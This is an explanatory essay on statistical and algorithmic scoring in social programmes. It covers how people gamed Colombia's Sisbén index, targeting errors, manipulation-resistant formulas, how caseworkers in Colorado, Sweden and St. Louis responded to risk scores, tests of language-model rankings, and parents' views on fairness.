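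The new version dropped income, which was easy to misreport, and relied most heavily on a home's *stratum*, an official grade for residential areas. People soon began asking for their homes to be given a lower stratum. CONPES's *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy document from Colombia's economic and social planning council, attributes these requests to a lack of controls over stratum changes.

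The third version of Sisbén, in use from 2011, dropped the stratum, and manipulation appeared in the reported type of dwelling instead. One type made up no more than 7% of homes in other surveys, but between 24% and 43% in Sisbén, depending on the area. One family reported moving from a house to a single room, with no other change, and its score fell from 12 to 5.1.

Municipal offices could calculate a provisional score before the central government issued the official one. According to CONPES, this let staff and residents find out which changes lowered a score. Anyone who can try different answers and see the resulting scores can learn a lot about a formula without reading it, however complicated it is.

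Secrecy also makes cheating harder to detect. People who know the cutoff can lower a score just enough to qualify, which produces the pile-up of scores just below the cutoff that Camacho and Conover found. People who don't know it may lower the score much further, so there would be no pile-up even if just as many people cheated. Outside researchers need the formula to check whether the scores match the answers.

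### Errors that nobody faked

A proxy means test makes many mistakes even when everyone tells the truth. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025) measures these mistakes with the *exclusion error*, the share of poor households refused (1 minus recall), and the *inclusion error*, the share of accepted households that aren't poor. Suppose a test explains half the variation in living standards, and a programme aims to reach the poorest fifth of households and has places for a fifth. The recall formula for normal distributions gives a recall of 57%, so both errors are 43%.

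Colombian planners estimated these errors by applying the third Sisbén formula to a national survey. Using income to define poverty, they found that the exclusion error rose from 19.8% in 2010 to 28.5% in 2015, and the inclusion error from 46.8% to 49.9%. Lying probably had little to do with these errors, because the survey wasn't an application for benefits. One likely cause is that the formula's weights came from the 2005 census. The formula also measured living conditions rather than income, so it was bound to miss some people with decent homes and little money.

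More complex models don't remove most of these errors. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that machine learning can predict consumption more accurately, but the gains in targeting are often modest and vary from place to place. Newer information about assets may not help much either. *Selección dinámica de beneficiarios de programas sociales*, an Inter-American Development Bank study, followed Colombian households before, during and after the 2020 economic crisis. It found no significant difference between scores updated to reflect lost assets and the usual fixed scores.

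Phone records can help when a government has no household register. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that a model using phone data in Togo had exclusion errors 4% to 21% lower than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9% to 35% higher than methods that would have needed a full register. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* suggests a different improvement, which is to fit the payment rule directly to the goal of reducing poverty. A proxy means test predicts consumption, and payments based on that prediction may not be the ones that reduce poverty most.

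Jordan's Takaful programme shows how a formula can fail people who answer honestly. It started in 2019 with World Bank support and pays families roughly $56 to $192 a month, according to CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University. It excludes families that don't meet basic conditions, then uses an algorithm to rank the rest by economic vulnerability. Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that this model of poverty is faulty and misses many people in hardship. AP (2023) gives the example of owners of modest businesses.

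According to Human Rights Watch, the World Bank has acknowledged problems with poverty targeting but claims the technology it is financing will make targeting more accurate, reliable and efficient. The technology may help with false or outdated records. It would help a struggling shopkeeper less, because confirming that the shop exists doesn't show that it earns enough to live on. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to move towards universal social protection, which would also give people less reason to look poor.

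### Designing a score that is hard to fake

An agency can choose questions whose answers are hard to fake. A cement floor is harder to hide from an interviewer than a television, and in Colombia there were stories of families borrowing children. People can guess that a television counts against them without seeing the formula. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, in which the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to its poverty census in some provinces. People there later reported 16% fewer of these televisions in a separate survey. Television sales didn't change, so people seem to have kept buying televisions and lied about owning them.

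Björkegren and colleagues developed a way to allow for manipulation when fitting a formula. In a simplified version with one input, an agency scores people by multiplying a behaviour x by a weight β. Changing the behaviour by d takes effort worth ½cd², where c is higher for behaviour that is harder to change. The person gains βd points, so if each point is worth 1, the best choice is d = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c.

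If β is 2 and c is 1, the score rises by 4 points. If c is 10, it rises by only 0.4. If everyone gained the same 4 points, the ranking wouldn't change, but some people find it easier to cheat than others. The agency therefore chooses the weight that should predict best after people have responded to it, by minimising

Σ (yᵢ − β(xᵢ + β/cᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is the outcome it wants to predict for person i. An ordinary regression leaves out the β/cᵢ. The new method tends to put less weight on inputs that are easy to fake, and it can produce a formula as readable as the old one.

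The researchers tested the method with 1,557 people in Kenya, using an app that recorded how they used their phones. First they paid people to change particular habits, to find out how hard each was to change. Then they offered rewards of up to 1,000 shillings for using a phone as, say, a high earner would, and randomly varied how much people knew about the formula. Disclosing the formula reduced the performance of standard models by an average of 23%, and that of the new method by about 8%.

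This is encouraging for supporters of published formulas, but the participants were competing for small rewards, and each could change only their own behaviour. A clerk who can edit a database can falsify an entry about a cement floor as easily as one about a television, so reweighting the questions wouldn't have stopped the kind of fraud found in Colombia.

Verification deals with that problem more directly. Colombian planners checked Sisbén against other records every month, and by September 2016 had suspended 150,635 people who were listed as dead. They also found a family that reported no income although the father earned more than 6.4 million pesos a month. Such records are less useful for informal workers, so an agency also needs to revisit some homes at random. It can also run cheap checks for clerks who repeatedly enter the same answers.

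Colombia plans to replace Sisbén with a register that classifies people by income, using existing data and what people declare. *¿El Sisbén sigue en pie?* (Rios, 2026) reports that the government postponed the change in September after thousands of complaints. The old system still faces criticism for missing poor people. In December, *Sisbén* (Rodríguez Rincón, 2026) reported on an Amnesty International analysis of Sisbén's role in keeping people out of two cash programmes.

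The Universidad de los Andes note considers constant renewal of the index the most important defence, because people eventually learn to get around any version. Björkegren and colleagues are more sceptical. In their simulations, periodically retraining a model on people's changed behaviour could work badly, and sometimes neither the model nor the behaviour stabilised. An agency can avoid learning from false answers by refitting its formula to a new survey that doesn't affect anyone's benefits. This would also correct outdated weights, whether or not it reduced cheating.

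### Does complexity protect a programme?

In the Kenyan experiment, people found it harder to manipulate how much the length of their calls varied than the average length. This provides some support for complexity, but the protection came from the choice of input, and a short published formula could also use variation in call length. A model with hundreds of inputs could still depend mainly on answers that are easy to fake.

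A 2013 study by Paul Niehaus and colleagues, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that adding more poverty indicators can worsen targeting when local officials are corrupt, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

A government could test whether complexity protects a programme from manipulation by randomly assigning municipalities to a short scorecard or a complex model, and publishing the formula in half of each group. An independent team would revisit a random sample of homes, including some that had been refused, and measure what the families actually owned and consumed. If publication led to many more false answers under the scorecard but not under the complex model, complexity would be protecting the programme. If false answers were equally common under both, the complex model would only make manipulation harder to detect, because scores would not pile up at the cutoff.

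The government should also vary who enters the data. If most of the cheating stopped when municipal staff could no longer edit the answers, controlling access to the database would matter more than keeping the formula secret.

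## How caseworkers and the public respond to scores

A score usually goes to a caseworker, who can follow it or ignore it. Supporters of simple models expect staff to use a score better when they can read its formula, because they can see what it leaves out and adjust for it. Researchers have learned a lot about how staff use scores, but much less about whether being able to read the formula changes how they use them.

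### Listening to caseworkers discuss a score

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, covering 207 reports. As part of a larger trial, the county had randomly chosen some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20.

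The score came from a regression that drew on 460 facts in government records. It predicted whether the child would be removed from home within two years. Fewer than 5% of children with scores below 9 were removed in that time, compared with 35% of those with a score of 20. Teams discussed each report, looked at the score and then decided. They had received three hours of training, and few knew how the score worked.

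Caseworkers focused on very high and very low scores and dismissed the ones in between. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed how often children with each score were removed from home, so caseworkers could have seen what a 12 meant, but they discussed only the score.

Caseworkers accepted the score without question when it matched their own view and usually found reasons to dismiss it when it didn't. Some thought the tool relied too heavily on a family's history, or on one risk such as a parent's drinking. Others pointed to things it couldn't take into account, such as whether the person reporting the family was trustworthy. Only two decisions changed, both from closing the case to looking into it, after scores of 16 and 20. The caseworkers didn't object to the tool in principle.

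A scorecard would have spared caseworkers some guesswork about the tool. Several assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the tool didn't use them. Staff were right that the tool ignored the new report they had just read. This was their best reason for overruling the score, and a scorecard would have confirmed it.

The study covers one county soon after it adopted the tool, and the staff knew researchers were recording them. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a larger effect in a trial covering 4,752 referrals of children in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though perhaps partly because children in foster care were no longer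 at home. The trial produced no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1% in counties that adopted risk scores, mainly among lower-risk children rather than those with the highest scores.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer workers at a child-abuse hotline followed the score more closely in their decisions than senior staff who had worked without it. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a score will gain influence as senior staff leave, and fewer people will be inclined to question it.

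### Overruling an algorithm in Sweden

Sweden's public employment service uses a model with 26 inputs to predict whether jobseekers will find work on their own. The model recommends that they either search independently or join a programme, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score, so a borderline case looks the same as a clear one.

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting, and the service assigns the meetings to caseworkers in no systematic order. This is much like random assignment, so differences in jobseekers' results probably come from the caseworkers' decisions.

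Caseworkers departed from the recommendation 13.5% of the time. Rambjer first tested whether they were better than the algorithm at picking people who could manage alone. As in the bail studies, nobody knows how people sent to a programme would have done without it. Rambjer estimated this from caseworkers who sent almost nobody to a programme, extending the pattern to a hypothetical caseworker who sent nobody.

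The caseworkers did slightly worse than the algorithm. Of every 1,000 people they left to search alone, about 13 fewer found full-time work within six months than if the algorithm had chosen the same number. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. The algorithm's choices were only 1.8 percentage points better than random selection. The difference would have been 2.8 points if officials hadn't added a rule that changed the cutoff according to how long someone had been unemployed.

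Rambjer also compared caseworkers who often overruled the algorithm with those who rarely did. Overruling it at the average rate reduced the share of all jobseekers who found full-time work within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. After a year, the effect on employment was no longer statistically significant, but earnings were still about 3% lower.

Caseworkers had to record a reason whenever the algorithm recommended job search assistance but they let the person search alone. These reasons suggest where caseworkers went wrong. The table compares the share of these people who found full-time work within six months with the share expected from random selection, about 56%.

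| Reason for overruling the algorithm | Jobseekers | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already working, or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Another organisation was already helping | 295 | −16.5 |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

Caseworkers evidently had some useful information that the model lacked. But people who declined help did very badly without it, and caseworkers had the power to insist. Official guidelines excluded company board members and people getting help elsewhere, so the results for those two groups are weaker evidence about anyone's judgement.

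Caseworkers who overruled the algorithm also changed who got help. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden, a wider gap than Rambjer's estimates of their job prospects could justify. Caseworkers narrowed the gap, bringing the shares to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of people born in Sweden. Their changes reduced employment among people born in Sweden and had no clear effect on employment among immigrants.

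In 2023 the service introduced a new model that lists the most important inputs behind each recommendation. At the same time, the service gave caseworkers more freedom to overrule the model, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't show whether the explanations helped.

### Short rules for what caseworkers already do

A simple model can also describe decisions that people made without one. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) studies homelessness services in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, when caseworkers had no formula for choosing who got what. It fits decision trees of at most four levels to records of the help each household received.

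The trees matched about three-quarters of 12,546 placements and revealed patterns that nobody had set as policy. For example, households headed by men with incomes below about $667 a month tended to get transitional housing, which is longer and more intensive than emergency shelter, if the man was under 23 or had called the hotline before. An auditor who saw this tree could ask why the sex of the head of household mattered.

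Pokharel and colleagues treat the placements that the trees predicted incorrectly as signs of caseworkers' discretion. Households that got transitional housing when the tree predicted a shelter were less vulnerable than others with the same prediction, but stood to benefit more from the better placement. The caseworkers had seen no predictions of benefit, so they seem to have judged this from experience.

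However, some of what looks like discretion may be caseworkers following a longer rule. The short tree predicted who went to a shelter with an AUC of 0.76 and boosted trees reached 0.95, so caseworkers were following fairly regular patterns that four levels of questions couldn't capture. The benefits are also estimates from a model, so they don't prove that the households did better.

### A budget for overrides

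If some overrides help and others do harm, an agency might want staff to save overrides for the cases that matter most. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should use a limited number of them. In its model, the standard rule gives each place to the neediest household, and an override gives the place to a household that would benefit more.

Let V(τ, k) be the greatest total benefit the caseworker can expect with τ decisions and k overrides left. The caseworker should use an override now if it gains at least

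V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is the value of keeping it for later.

Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left and can override the score in only one of them. At each decision there is a 50% chance that an override would gain nothing, a 25% chance that it would gain 2 points of benefit and a 25% chance that it would gain 10. Saving the override for the second decision gains 3 points on average, so at the first decision the caseworker should pass up a gain of 2 but take a gain of 10. If every useful override gained 6 points instead, waiting would still gain 3 on average, but the caseworker should use the override at the first opportunity to gain from it.

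These choices depend on how unequal the gains are, so multiplying all the gains by the same number wouldn't change the choices. Patience is worthwhile when a few overrides do far more good than the rest.

The St. Louis records are partly consistent with this. When the short tree predicted transitional housing for a household, caseworkers were less likely to send that household to a shelter if more people had recently left transitional housing. Caseworkers also departed from the tree's predictions more often on Mondays, but that could be because difficult cases wait over the weekend. These caseworkers received no recommendations to follow or override and faced no limit on overrides, so the data can't show how a formal limit would work.

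Pokharel and colleagues don't propose such a limit, but suggest that software should help staff judge when to use their discretion as well as which cases need attention. A hard limit would be risky if a data error suddenly produced many wrong scores. The Swedish results point to restricting particular reasons for an override, such as a jobseeker's refusal, while leaving caseworkers free to act on news of a job.

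### Does seeing the formula help people catch mistakes?

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this directly in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), though with apartment prices rather than public services. Volunteers estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some volunteers could see the formula and others couldn't, but the model's predictions were the same.

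People who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and people who could see a formula were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers overloaded them. Bell and colleagues also found that people could be more confused by a readable model than by an opaque one.

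The result of the apartment experiment is a problem for the argument that readable scores lead to better decisions, but the volunteers were not experts. A caseworker who knows that an eviction notice was a clerical error can subtract its 2 points from the score, and the experiment didn't test that kind of correction.

Even a very simple score can change what people are trying to achieve. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Kube and colleagues in which 458 online participants chose which of two homeless households should get transitional housing. Some saw only facts about the households, while others also saw each household's risk of becoming homeless again, labelled low, medium or high. The labels nudged undecided participants towards helping lower-risk households and strengthened the preferences of those who already leaned one way.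 Making scores easier to read wouldn't prevent this, since participants already understood the labels.

### Asking a language model to rank people

Some agencies may want to ask a language model who should come first instead of using a scorecard or predictive model. Pokharel and colleagues tried this with answers to the VI-SPDAT and another questionnaire in St. Louis. They showed language models two households at a time, asked which should get transitional housing and combined the choices into a ranking.

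The rankings changed from one run to the next and differed between models. They also did not match the questionnaire scores, and were worse than those scores at predicting whom caseworkers helped. But in the simpler experiment with pairs of households, the models made choices broadly similar to those of ordinary people.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend two checks before an agency relies on such a ranking. The first is for circular answers, where a model prefers Blum to Hong, Hong to Evans and Evans to Blum. It uses the *coefficient of consistency*:

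ζ = 1 − (circular triples ÷ the most there could be).

Five households can form at most five circular triples, so a single circular triple gives a ζ of 0.8. The second check, *Kendall's τ*, compares the rankings from two runs. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If two runs disagree about two of the ten pairs of households, τ is 0.6.

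An agency needs to check both whether a model gives circular answers within a run and whether its rankings are stable between runs, because a model that put people in a new random order each time would never give circular answers within a run. Among the three models tested, Llama gave the fewest circular answers and Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs. Neither check detects bias, since a model could pass both and still put the same group last every time.

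Newer models may well be more consistent than these, though a fixed scorecard always gives the same answers the same score. An auditor would still have no agreed outcome to test a language model's ranking against, because a model asked for its opinion has no stated target variable.

### What parents consider fair

Johnson and Zhang asked 4,378 parents of current and former American schoolchildren how a district should choose which pupils get a tutor. Each parent compared an algorithm, which predicts who will have to repeat ninth grade, with one of four alternatives: a counsellor's judgement, parents' requests, a simple rule, or a lottery weighted towards pupils in need. All five methods took account of family finances and school performance.

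In every comparison, most parents thought the algorithm fairer than the alternative. The share was 81% when the alternative was the lottery, 61% when it was the simple rule, and only 54% to 56% when it was counsellors or parents' requests.

The majorities were narrow, and opinion differed widely by education and politics. Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those with no education beyond high school. The figures were 62% for liberals and 32% for conservatives. Less educated parents were also more favourable to counsellors, but liberals and conservatives showed no such divide over counsellors. Race made little consistent difference.

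Nearly all parents wanted tutors to go to the pupils who needed them most, which is why so many disliked the lottery. They disagreed about how to identify those pupils. Parents who favoured the algorithm liked that it left out personal feelings, while those who favoured counsellors or parents thought a person could notice things missing from the data.

The parents then read that the algorithm had wrongly rated pupils who often changed schools as having little need, because it lacked their earlier grades. Many of these pupils came from poorer families. Before reading this, 63% of parents had judged the algorithm fairer than the alternative. Afterwards, 43% thought the district should use it. Of those who had initially favoured it, 37% now opposed it, and the poorest and least educated parents were among the most likely to change their minds. Nobody told the parents about the biases of the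 other four methods, so the survey probably exaggerates how much support the algorithm would lose in a full debate.

These answers are discouraging for critics who would replace predictions with lotteries. They also weaken the claim that people trust categories more because they can understand them. The survey provides less evidence about simple models, because it did not compare a readable algorithm with an opaque one. But some parents preferred the algorithm to the simple rule because they thought it considered more information, and they might object to a five-line scorecard because it is so short.

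### The missing trial

None of these studies compared how caseworkers respond to the same score when they can and can't see how it was calculated. An agency could do this by randomly dividing its caseworkers into four groups. The first would work without a score, the second would see only the total from a scorecard, and the third would see the same total with the points for each line. The fourth would see the score from a more accurate opaque model.

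Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the effect of readability, and comparing the second and fourth would show whether a more accurate score still improves decisions when staff can ignore it. Independent reviewers would check a random sample of files for wrong or missing facts, to see which caseworkers had corrected for them. The agency would also track what happened to applicants, including those it turned away.

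Such a trial would need about 20,000 people per group to detect a difference as small as the 1.4 points in the Swedish employment results, and more if results varied a lot between caseworkers. Sweden's employment service could reach that number within a year, but most housing offices couldn't. Those offices could still measure how often staff corrected errors, which should need far fewer cases if the effect is large.

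A smaller agency could also display the score in some sessions and not in others. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) describe a large American county where this happened by accident, because a technical constraint let child-protection staff see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. An agency doing this on purpose should choose the sessions at random, in case morning reports differ from afternoon ones.
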